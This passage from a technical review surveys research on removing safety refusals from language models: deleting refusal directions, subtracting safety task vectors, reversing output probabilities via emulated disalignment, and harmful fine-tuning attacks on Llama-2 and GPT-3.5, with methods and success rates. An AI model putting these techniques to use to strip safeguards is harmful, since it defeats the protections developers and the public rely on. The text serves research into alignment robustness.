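Deleting the directions showed much clearer differences between them. Joad and colleagues measured what percentage of refusals of harmful requests became non-refusals after each deletion. Deleting a single category's direction converted at most 14 percent in Gemma-2-9B, 14 to 39 percent in Llama-3-8B, and 1 to 74 percent in Qwen-7B. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories converted 81, 70 and 87 percent respectively.

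A simplified calculation shows how adding and deleting can differ in this way. Suppose refusal depends on a shared direction $c = (1, 0)$, while the direction computed from one category is $r = (0.5, 0.87)$, at 60 degrees to it. Adding $r$ to an activation moves it half a unit along $c$, so an editor can make up for the angle by adding $2r$, which has the same effect along $c$ as adding $c$ itself. Deleting $r$ from the activation $(4, 0)$ gives about $(3, -1.7)$, which still has three-quarters of its original component along $c$. The editor can't reduce this further by deleting $r$ again, because the activation no longer has any component along $r$.

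Joad and colleagues found signs of such a shared part using sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A small core of dictionary entries was active across the categories of refusal, while others were specific to one category or style. Deleting the mixed direction, which is still a single vector, removed most refusals. So refusal can have several parts even when deleting one well-chosen direction suppresses most of it.

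Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many dimensions someone must edit to control refusal. They compared edits along one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals that come from safety training, deleting one dimension was enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests, and editing more dimensions gave little extra control. Several ways of computing the direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. These results agree with Wollschläger and colleagues that many refusal directions exist, but not that deleting more of them helps.

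When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every request, however, deleting the safety direction did little to stop the refusals. Even deleting five dimensions computed from examples of these refusals was ineffective in Llama, and in Qwen it made the replies less coherent. When the instruction was to refuse only harmful requests, deleting the one safety direction still worked. This complicates the explanation for Llama-2's results with its system prompt, which was also a safety instruction, although the models and the wording were different.

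A vector represents one direction, whether it has one non-zero entry or thousands. For example, $(0.7, 0.7)$ has two equal entries but is a single direction. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that the length of a vector for refusal on sensitive topics in an 80-billion-parameter reasoning model was spread over many of its entries. The paper takes this as a sign that refusal is not concentrated in a single direction, but the number of non-zero entries is a poor guide to the number of directions.

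### Harmfulness, topic and refusal

The usual refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it may represent the judgement that a request is harmful as well as the tendency to refuse. Joad and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Sun (2026) that separates a direction for detecting harm from one for refusing. They also cite Zhao and colleagues (2025) for evidence that a model may encode harmfulness by the end of the user's text, before the position where it is about to reply.

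Adversarial suffixes offer another way to separate a model's refusal from its recognition of harm. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, whereas Zou and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, found that suffixes left a model's representation of harmfulness largely intact. If both results hold for the same model, it can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups used different methods.

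The direction may also contain the topic of the request, since requests for help with hacking differ from requests for recipes in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tried to remove the topic component by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects. But deleting the resulting directions stopped at most one of ten refusals in a two-billion-parameter model, while deleting directions from an unmatched comparison stopped all ten.

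Petrov thinks the edit failed because matching the topics left a vector too short to have an effect. This would not apply to the standard deletion formula, which first rescales the direction to length one, so its original length doesn't affect how much is removed. Another possibility is that a small difference between averages is harder to estimate accurately, so the matched directions pointed partly the wrong way. The experiment used only one small model and ten test requests, so it can't establish which explanation is right. It does show that the choice of harmless requests can determine whether an edit works, so a failed edit is weak evidence that a model resists deletion.

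### A model with 320 billion parameters

The models in these experiments were small by current standards, and most had a simpler structure than today's largest open-weight models. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, applied the deletion to Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 320 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 288 alternative sub-networks, called experts, and use only eight of them for each token.

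Its residual stream is also split into four parallel streams, which the model mixes at every layer. In principle, mixing could bring a deleted direction back. Here it can't, because the model only multiplies whole streams by ordinary numbers and adds them up. If two streams $h_1$ and $h_2$ have no component along $r$, then for any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$r \cdot (a h_1 + b h_2) = a\,(r \cdot h_1) + b\,(r \cdot h_2) = 0$$

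and the same holds for four.

Shi and colleagues edited the model's weights to delete one direction, then tested the model on seven sets of harmful requests. Refusal fell by 41 to 89 percentage points. The smallest drop was on a set where the original model refused only 51 percent of requests, so its refusal rate had less room to fall. On the other six sets, the original model refused at least 92 percent of requests and the edited model refused between 8 and 48 percent. Of 799 requests with usable results, 546 went from refused to not refused and two went the other way. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by no more than one point, although given the statistical uncertainty, the drop on MMLU could be as large as 3.7 points.

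The effect was specific to the chosen direction. On one of the sets, the model refused 99 percent of requests both before any edit and after the researchers deleted a random direction at right angles to the refusal direction. Deleting the refusal direction itself lowered the refusal rate to 32 percent. The researchers tried only one random direction.

Refusal depended on more than one kind of component. Shi and colleagues deleted the direction separately from the outputs of the attention layers, the experts, and the remaining dense layers, which process every token. These deletions lowered refusal by 3.9, 14.8 and 1.6 points, about 20 points in total. Deleting the direction from all three at once lowered it by 77.6 points. A plausible explanation is that the components can partly substitute for one another, so the model keeps refusing as long as some of them still write to the direction.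 The researchers caution that the figures describe the effect of the edit and don't show where the model represents refusal.

The edited model still refused requests on some subjects much more often than on others. In the StrongREJECT set, it refused 62 percent of requests about violence, 50 percent of those about sexual content, 48 percent of those about hate and harassment, and 15 percent of those about illegal goods and services. Each category had fewer than 30 requests, so these percentages are rough, but a second set of requests showed a similar pattern.

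If refusals on these subjects used additional directions, deleting more of them should have lowered the refusal rate further. Shi and colleagues computed new directions only from requests about violence, sexual content and hate, and deleted between one and 12 of them. The original model refused 99 percent of the test requests on these subjects. Deleting one direction reduced that to 38 percent, but the rate didn't fall steadily as more were deleted. It was highest, at 47 percent, with five deleted and lowest, at 20 percent, with eight. With more deletions, the model also left more replies unfinished, which lowers the refusal rate without making the model more compliant.

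Removing a single direction eliminated most refusals even in a model of this size, but the rest persisted when the researchers removed a dozen. The experiment covers one model and doesn't establish what produces the remaining refusals or whether a different method would remove them. The researchers' company published the edited model before the paper appeared.

### Older and newer releases

Model developers may also have changed their safety training in ways that make deletion harder. The developer of an alternative method reported that deleting a direction works well on older models but often fails on the latest ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family.

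Young edited every model with at least three methods that delete directions and with the alternative method, which adjusts the weights until their outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, without looking for a direction. Every search had the same nominal number of attempts and the same limit on how far an edit could shift the model's predictions for harmless requests. An automatic judge then counted refusals of 972 harmful requests that were not used in the search.

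The table shows the change in the refusal rate from the older to the newer release, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more often.

| Older and newer release | Before editing | After deleting directions (average) | After the alternative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
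| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Refusals did not become harder to remove in every pair of models. The OLMo pair best supports the developer's claim. Its two original models refused about equally often, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals after directions were deleted. In the Mistral pair, the newer original model refused more than the older one, but the editing methods removed that advantage.

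Chance in the search accounts for some of these differences. When Young repeated the searches on the smallest pair with a different random starting point, the edited models' refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point increase found with the alternative method disappeared. Young ran each search only once on the larger models and had to assume similar variation. Young modelled the expected variation in two ways, and the OLMo increase after deleting directions was the only difference after editing that exceeded it in both.

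The results also depended on the choice of test requests. The small Gemma increase after deleting directions came entirely from a set of malicious-code requests that Young had compiled. The newer model's refusal rate was 49 points higher on that set but 7 points lower on the public sets.

Young's results also bear on the dispute over whether refusal depends on one direction or several. In all ten models, deleting four directions found with a self-organising map left fewer refusals than simply deleting the mean-difference direction. But in seven of the ten, a refined edit that deleted only one direction and limited side effects on the weights left fewer refusals than the four-direction edit. The method of deletion can therefore matter more than the number of directions deleted. Young's version of the four-direction method differed from that of Piras and colleagues and may have understated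 its effectiveness.

A model can also keep refusing after an edit for reasons unrelated to safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output, entry by entry, before adding it to the residual stream. Suppose the refusal direction is $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and an edited layer produces $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $r$. If the model then doubles the second entry, the output becomes $(0.8, -1.2)$, which has a component of −0.48 along $r$, so part of the deleted direction has returned. When Young corrected one of the editing methods for this rescaling, refusals fell in all four of these models, by 3.1 to 19.9 points, though two lost considerable ability.

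Gemma-4-31B gave the most misleading result. Deleting its mean-difference direction left the refusal rate at 90 percent, about where it started, so the model would have looked highly resistant on this evidence alone. The alternative method reduced the rate to 0.6 percent.

Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four refused fewer requests than Young's best edit of the same model. One edited copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 percent of the requests, compared with 14.0 percent for Young's best edit, and a copy of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7 percent, compared with 10.8 percent. Their average scores on ability tests stayed within one point of the unedited models' scores. The newer OLMo model's apparent resistance therefore held only against searches of the size and kind that Young ran.

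## Negating the difference between a base model and its aligned version

Subtracting more than the full post-training task vector moves an aligned model's weights past those of the base model, and the result might behave worse than a model that never had safety training. Most of what researchers know about this kind of reversal comes from experiments on making models safer and from a method that reverses a model's output probabilities without changing its weights.

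### Removing toxicity by subtraction

Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 Large, an early language model, produce less toxic text by first training a more toxic version of it. They fine-tuned the model on online comments with high toxicity scores, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 percent. The change in the weights was a task vector for toxicity, and they subtracted a multiple of it from the original model's weights. This reduced the original model's share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent. Its perplexity on a control text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9, so it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

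Other ways of changing the model worked less well. A random vector of the same size had no measurable effect. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxic outputs to 1.8 percent and raised perplexity to 17.2. Training the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion, which means the model could no longer produce language.

This arithmetic is the same whatever the fine-tuning taught. If the training examples had been refusals, the task vector would have pointed towards refusing, and subtracting it from the original model might have produced one that refused less than the original. The toxicity results make this plausible because subtraction reduced toxicity below the original model's level. Toxic outputs were at 57 percent for the model fine-tuned on toxic text, 4.8 percent for the original model and 0.8 percent after the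 task vector was subtracted from the original.

Subtraction can also remove abilities. When Ilharco and colleagues subtracted task vectors for eight image-recognition tasks from an image model, its average accuracy on those tasks fell from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while its accuracy on a separate control task fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. Reversing safety training this way could therefore remove other abilities too, because the vector from a base model to its aligned version contains much more than safety.

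### A vector for one behaviour

Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation as well as to refuse. Suppose, as a simplification, that one weight controls instruction following and another controls refusal, and that post-training moves them from $(1.0, 1.0)$ to $(1.4, 1.2)$. Subtracting those changes from the base model's weights gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. A model with these weights might refuse less than the base model, but it would also be worse at following instructions. An attacker would prefer $(1.4, 0.8)$, which reverses the change to refusal and keeps the change to instruction following, but getting there requires a vector for refusal alone.

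Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, isolate a behaviour by fine-tuning the same model twice, once on examples of the behaviour and once on examples of its opposite. If $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights and $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ for the two results, the vector is

$$w = (\theta_+ - \theta_0) - (\theta_- - \theta_0) = \theta_+ - \theta_-$$

Changes that both rounds of training make cancel out. For example, both might move the first weight from 1.0 to 1.3 as the model learns the style of the examples, while one moves the second weight to 1.2 and the other moves it to 0.8. Then $w$ is $(0, 0.4)$. Adding a multiple of $w$ to a model should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should strengthen the opposite.

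Fierro and Roger call this contrastive weight steering. They used it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and to make a model misaligned. It often generalised further than activation steering, changing behaviour more on tests unlike the training examples before it damaged general abilities. When a model had become more sycophantic or less likely to refuse while learning another task, the method could also partly undo the change without losing the model's gains on that task.

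This is direct evidence that a vector in the weights can push a model towards good or bad conduct. But training examples defined the behaviour at both ends of that vector. The vector from a base model to an aligned one has examples only at the aligned end, so the training doesn't determine how a model should behave when that vector is subtracted from the base.

### Moving along the safety vector

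There is much less direct evidence on negating a safety vector in the weights than on deleting the refusal direction, where it extends to a model with about 320 billion parameters. The closest experiments move between a base model and its aligned version, or past the aligned version towards stronger refusal.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, gradually moved the weights from the base version of Llama-2-7B to its chat version and measured the attack success rate on 80 harmful requests at each step. The rate was much lower at the chat end and stayed equally low for some distance around the chat model. Subtracting a small part of the task vector would therefore leave the refusals in place.

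Refusals were measured less reliably for the base model. It often repeated the prompt's safety instructions when given the chat model's prompt format, and a detector that matched typical refusal phrases counted these replies as refusals.

Peng and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved the weights of four aligned models in random directions. Each model stayed safe within a certain distance of its original weights, then lost its safety almost all at once. They call the region within that distance the safety basin. General ability instead declined gradually from the start.

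For movement past the aligned model, the evidence comes from Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They trained a small model on an artificial language in which each input combined an operation with the things it applied to, much as "design" can combine with "bicycle" or "bomb". Neither part was unsafe alone. They taught the model to carry out instructions, and then to give a fixed null response to unsafe combinations. Because safety training was a separate stage, the resulting change in the weights, $\Delta W$, contained little else. They then varied its strength:

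$$W = W_{\text{instructed}} + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the model's activations for safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 strengthened this effect and made the weakest safety training method more robust to jailbreaks without harming performance on safe inputs. Reversal would need a negative $\alpha$. The results for positive values suggest that a negative value would have some effect, but they aren't enough to predict how the model would behave. The model already complies with unsafe requests at $\alpha = 0$, so there may be little refusal left to remove.

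Other work subtracts a vector for harm, as Ilharco and colleagues did. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) fine-tunes a model on harmful examples, keeps only the largest entries in the resulting vector, and subtracts a multiple of them from the original model. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) edits a model's activations as well as its parameters. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for Llama 2 was 42.4 percent before any edit, 24.9 percent after subtracting a harm vector, and 11.8 percent after editing both parameters and activations.

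In Llama-2-7B, harmful fine-tuning moved the model almost exactly at right angles to the direction of alignment, rather than back along it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, computed the direction from the base model to the aligned one, then fine-tuned the aligned model on harmful examples and computed the direction of that change. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.0006, whereas it would have been close to −1 if harmful fine-tuning had retraced the path of alignment. Yang and colleagues attach importance to the higher figure for random directions, 0.0085, but both figures correspond to angles within half a degree of a right angle.

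Yang and colleagues also report that a model's weights can move far along the alignment direction without making it unsafe, while a small step in the harmful direction does. The safe range along the alignment direction must have a limit, because subtracting the whole vector restores the unaligned model. But the result suggests that reversing alignment is an inefficient way to remove it. Moving the weights in many different directions can remove a model's refusals, and fine-tuning does so with a much smaller change than returning to the base model.

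### Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

The damage a reversal would do to a model depends on whether safety and general ability share directions in the weights. If a few directions held only the safety training, someone could subtract along them and leave the rest of the model alone. Researchers disagree about whether such a safety subspace exists, where a subspace is a set of directions and all their combinations.

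Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LSSF* that it does. They wanted to restore refusals in models that had lost them during fine-tuning. They first made an aligned model unsafe and reversed the sign of the change to get a safety vector. Next they ran harmful requests, paired with refusals, through the aligned model to find the main directions in each layer's output. They kept only the part of the safety vector that lay along these directions, and called it the low-rank part because it uses few of the available directions.

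Another vector came from further safety training that taught Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks. The whole vector made the model refuse more but badly damaged its other abilities. Its low-rank part increased refusal just as much without the damage.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal of harmful requests | Reasoning score | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 87% | 68.3 | 81.7 |
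| With the whole vector from further safety training | 98% | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| With only the low-rank part | 98% | 68.5 | 81.9 |

Losses this large are unusual for safety training, so some of the damage probably came from the dataset. But the same contrast appeared when Zhou, Qiu and colleagues repaired the safety of a Llama model trained to sort questions by topic. Adding the whole safety vector, an earlier method, cut the model's accuracy from 63 to 25 percent. Adding the low-rank part instead left accuracy at 64 percent and raised refusal on one test set from 4 to 100 percent.

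The artificial-language experiments of Jain and colleagues also support a separate component. The change from safety training had a large effect on activations for unsafe inputs and almost none on those for safe inputs. If $a$ is the activation for a safe input, then $\Delta W a \approx 0$, and for any $k$

$$(W_{\text{safe}} - k\,\Delta W)\,a \approx W_{\text{safe}}\,a$$

where $W_{\text{safe}}$ is the table of weights after safety training. An editor could subtract any moderate multiple of the vector and hardly change how that layer handles safe inputs.

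Models may also use separate weights to generate harmful content. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified the weights that three models relied on to generate different types of harmful content. The weights for different types overlapped with one another much more than with the weights the models used to answer trivia questions. This result concerns the ability to generate harmful content, not the tendency to refuse, but it also suggests that harmfulness is at least partly separable from ordinary ability.

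Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters and reached the opposite conclusion. For each table of weights, they took the difference between the base and aligned models and ranked its directions by size. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful examples. Both kinds of training put equal shares of their weight changes into the top alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, the harmful training should have put a larger share there.

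The top directions were still unusually influential. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of a change that lay along them, it affected both mathematics and harmfulness more than an equally large part along random directions did. They concluded that the top directions show where a model is sensitive to training in general.

They also tried to filter out the harm caused by fine-tuning on a mixed dataset of four-fifths mathematics and one-fifth harmful examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on this mixture raised its mathematics accuracy from 74 to 81 percent and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the models, removing the part of the fine-tuning change along the top alignment directions reduced both scores. It lowered mathematics accuracy more than removing random directions did, and was no better at reducing harmfulness.

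In another test, they measured how much the main directions of different changes overlapped. Harmful training overlapped more with mathematics training than with alignment. This is evidence against a shared safety subspace, but it is little help in judging whether subtraction would work, because the overlap measure ignores sign. For two single directions $u$ and $v$, it reduces to $(u \cdot v)^2$, which is the same for $u$ and $-u$, so a change that exactly undid alignment would get the same score as one that doubled it.

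Ponkshe and colleagues found no distinct safety subspace in activations either, since harmful and harmless prompts used largely the same directions. This is compatible with the experiments on the refusal direction, because a model can distinguish prompts by how far their activations lie along a shared direction. For example, if harmless prompts cluster around 1 on a line and harmful ones around 3, their subspaces overlap completely, but the model can still easily tell them apart.

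The findings on weights may be compatible for a similar reason. Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by how much post-training had changed the weights along them, whereas Zhou, Qiu and colleagues chose theirs by how the model processed harmful requests and refusals. The largest changes could mostly reflect general learning, while a smaller part of the vector controls refusal. In a table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested would contain 40 directions, so a few specific to safety could go undetected among them.

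The evidence therefore suggests that a component can strengthen refusal with little loss of other abilities, though it would not show up among the largest differences between a base and an aligned model. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues tested this component only by adding it. Subtracting it past the base model might do as little damage to other abilities, but their results don't show this.

### Reversal in output probabilities

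Someone who has both a base model and its aligned version can reverse the alignment without editing any weights. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) runs the two models side by side, compares the probabilities they give to each possible next token, and chooses tokens by exaggerating the difference in the direction away from alignment.

The method rests on a standard result about training with rewards. Suppose that developers train a base model to earn a high reward $r$, with a penalty for straying too far from the base model's probabilities. In the ideal case, the probability that the aligned model gives to a reply $y$ to a request $x$ is

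$$\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of a well-rewarded reply and shrinks that of a poorly rewarded one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given request, so it doesn't affect how the reward ranks those replies. Anyone with both models can therefore work out the reward implied by the training, even if the developer never published it. If alignment made the model safer, harmful replies should have low implied rewards. Zhou, Liu and colleagues confirmed this using pairs of safe and harmful replies to the same requests.

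Reversing the sign of the reward, with a strength $\alpha$, gives the probabilities of a model trained to earn as little of it as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{reversed}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{-\alpha r(x,y)} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

In log space, this starts from the base model and subtracts $\alpha$ times the difference between the aligned model and the base. It has the same form as subtracting a task vector from the base model's weights.

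Suppose a model can only comply with a request or refuse it. The base model complies half the time and the aligned model 10 percent of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, complying gets a score of $0.5^2 / 0.1 = 2.5$ and refusing gets $0.5^2 / 0.9 \approx 0.28$. The reversed model's probability of complying is $2.5 / 2.78$, or 90 percent. If the aligned model had complied only 1 percent of the time, the reversed model would comply 99 percent of the time.

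| Aligned model complies | Implied reward for complying | Reversed model complies, α = 0.3 | Reversed model complies, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.6 | 66% | 90% |
| 1% | −3.9 | 80% | 99% |

The measured effects were smaller. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested four families of models with about 7 billion parameters on three datasets, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless queries. They instructed the base model to be malicious, which gave the method a more harmful starting point. For comparison, they gave the same instruction to the base and aligned models running alone. They also tried the method without an aligned model, by contrasting the base model under the malicious instruction with the same model under a harmless one. The table shows the average percentage of replies that two automatic judges rated as harmful.

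| Family | Base model | Aligned model | Base model contrasted with itself | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama-2 | 21.3 | 2.1 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 15.3 | 11.1 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 27.4 | 9.0 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

In every family, the reversed model was 1.6 to 2.1 times as harmful as the base model, which had no safety training, so this was a full reversal. But part of the increase came from contrasting the base model with itself. For Llama-2, that alone raised the harmful rate by 6.7 points, and contrasting the base model with the aligned model added another 9.0. For Alpaca, contrasting the base model with itself produced about two-thirds of the increase.

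Defenders can also use the difference between the two models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) penalises tokens that a base model favours more than its aligned version does, which pushes the output further towards safety.

### Whether stronger alignment makes reversal more dangerous

Zhou, Liu and colleagues draw a striking conclusion from their method. The more work developers put into making a model safe, they argue, the more harm it could do if someone reversed that work. In the two-outcome example, the aligned model that complied with fewer requests did produce the more compliant reversed model. To hold for real models, the argument needs five premises:

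1. The attacker has a suitable base model as well as the aligned one.
2. The difference between the two models is mainly a matter of safety.
3. Stronger safety training makes that difference larger in a way that matters.
4. The attacker can reverse the larger difference without making the output incoherent.
5. Replies that judges rate as more harmful would help someone do more harm.

A developer can deny attackers the matching base model by publishing only the aligned version, but this is weaker protection than it appears because the method only requires the two models to share a token vocabulary. Contrasting the Llama-2 base model with an aligned model from the Llama-1 family gave a harmful rate of 41.3 percent, compared with 42.2 percent using Llama-2's own aligned version at the same strength. An attacker would still need a base model with the right vocabulary and access to both models'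 probabilities for every possible token.

Arithmetic on weights requires both models to have the same architecture and starting weights, because otherwise their weights don't correspond. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoid this requirement for models that match images with text. They record how fine-tuning changes the match between sample images and captions, then adjust a different model to show the same change or its opposite. Negating a task this way lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on that task and 4.5 points on a control task. This doesn't show that the technique could transfer a reversal of refusal between language models, but future methods may not need a shared base.

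For most of the pairs tested, alignment also taught the model to hold a conversation, so the implied reward covers more than safety. Reversing it could make replies less helpful as well as more harmful. The Alpaca pair is a partial exception because its base model had already learned to follow instructions, so the two versions differed less. This pair tolerated a much stronger reversal than the others and became the most harmful. One pair can't establish the cause, but the result fits the idea that a vector for safety alone is easier to reverse without making replies less helpful.

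It is doubtful that stronger alignment increases the danger, even in the simple example. Cutting the aligned model's compliance from 10 to 1 percent raises the reversed model's from 90 to 99 percent, but a further cut to 0.1 percent adds less than one percentage point, because compliance can't exceed 100 percent. The four model families show no clear pattern either. Llama-2's aligned model was the safest, with a harmful rate of 2.1 percent, and Mistral's was the least safe, but reversal multiplied the base model's harmful rate by about 1.7 in both families. These comparisons are rough because the base models and the strength of the reversal differed.

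A more controlled test gave the argument some support. Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a series of models from one base with increasing amounts of safety training, then reversed each of them. Up to a point, safer models became more harmful after reversal, even more so than models trained directly to be harmful. But the trend did not hold for the most strongly aligned model. Its reversed version gave short replies with little harmful content, and direct training was far more effective at making the model harmful.

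The breakdown probably results from how the method generates text. The formula for the reversed model applies to whole replies, but a language model produces one token at a time, and nobody can compare the probabilities of every possible reply. The method therefore applies the formula to each token separately, without considering what text could follow. Zhou, Liu and colleagues suspect that this approximation is too crude when a model is very strongly aligned.

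Dividing by the aligned model's probabilities can also make nonsense more likely, because an aligned model gives a very low probability to both nonsense and harmful replies, and the formula raises both. Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of 0.001 in the base model and 0.000001 in the aligned one, while the chances of complying and refusing are about the same as before. At full strength, the nonsense token's score is $0.001^2 / 0.000001 = 1$, compared with 2.5 for complying and 0.28 for refusing, so the reversed model would produce it 26 percent of the time. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it would do so less than 1 percent of the time.

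Something similar happened with Llama-2. Zhou, Liu and colleagues used a strength of 0.3 for the results in the table. In their sample replies, the output became repetitive at 0.6 and turned into strings of asterisks and broken links at 1.0. The 90 and 99 percent in the two-outcome example therefore require a strength at which Llama-2's replies stopped making sense.

The difference between a base model and its aligned version also shrinks over the course of a reply. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* measured this for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, using a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The difference was about 1.8 at the start of a reply and about 0.5 later on. Most of what an attacker could reverse is therefore in the opening words, where a model begins to refuse or comply. After that, the two models largely agree, so reversing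 their remaining differences should add little.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that harmfulness rose and then fell in the same way as strength increased in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the effect isn't confined to very small models. But all four families date from 2023, and newer models have had more extensive post-training, which would make the difference between base and aligned versions larger and more varied. According to the argument, this should make reversal more dangerous, but the breakdown in the controlled test suggests it could make reversal less effective.

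The premise about harm is the weakest, because the judges looked for content such as harassment and hate, which a reply can contain without being useful to someone planning a crime. When a user asked the reversed Llama-2 model why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving, it answered with an insulting tirade about Americans, which both judges rated as harmful. On one dataset, the share of harmless queries that drew a harmful reply rose from between 5 and 8 percent, depending on the judge, to about 23 percent. Zhou, Liu and colleagues explain that the malicious instruction leads the model to begin with something hostile, which makes the conversation look harmful, and the method then pushes it further in that direction.

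An attacker who wants competent help has little reason to use a model made this way. The method changes how likely each reply is, but it can't add knowledge that neither model has. It also starts from the base model and moves away from the aligned one, which works against the instruction following added in post-training. Deleting the refusal direction from the aligned model keeps that training and doesn't require a second model or a reversal.

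## Removing safeguards by fine-tuning

An attacker can remove a released model's refusals by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, without knowing anything about its safety directions. Researchers demonstrated such fine-tuning attacks in 2023, the year before Arditi and colleagues published their work on the refusal direction. By 2026, researchers had benchmarked several kinds of fine-tuning on 21 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

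### How training differs from editing a direction

To delete the refusal direction, an editor has to find it first, and a poor choice can leave most refusals in place. Fine-tuning starts instead from requests paired with the replies the attacker wants. For a request $x$ and a reply made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training tries to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

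Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token of the reply, based on the request and the reply so far. The loss is large when the model finds the reply unlikely, as an aligned model does when the reply is harmful. The optimiser, the algorithm that runs the training, works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. These responses together form the gradient, $\nabla L$. In the simplest version, the optimiser then moves the weights a short step against the gradient and repeats the process:

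$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The attacker chooses the examples, and the optimiser finds the direction. That direction need not be one that anybody would have guessed. In Llama-2-7B, harmful fine-tuning moved the weights almost exactly at right angles to the line between the base and aligned models.

Fine-tuning's flexibility helps when a model resists a simpler edit. In Young's tests, deleting one direction left most of Gemma-4-31B's refusals in place, but adjusting its weights towards a target removed nearly all of them. However, fine-tuning requires suitable examples, and it can damage abilities the attacker wants to keep, because the optimiser can make any change that lowers the loss.

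### The attacks of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, attacked Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through an online service. They tested each model on 330 harmful requests and counted the replies that GPT-4 gave the worst score on a five-point scale. Training on ten harmful examples raised the share of these replies from 0.3 to 50.0 percent for Llama-2 and from 1.8 to 88.8 percent for GPT-3.5, and the GPT-3.5 attack cost less than $0.20. With 100 examples, the shares reached 80.0 and 91.8 percent.

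Even ten nontoxic examples that taught the models to put obedience first raised the rate to as much as 72.1 percent for Llama-2 and 87.3 percent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the examples.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked eight open-weight chat models from five organisations by fine-tuning each on 100 examples. The models answered between 0 and 25.5 percent of 200 harmful questions before the attack and between 98 and 99.5 percent afterwards. Each model's average score on six tests of general ability fell by at most one point, and some averages rose.

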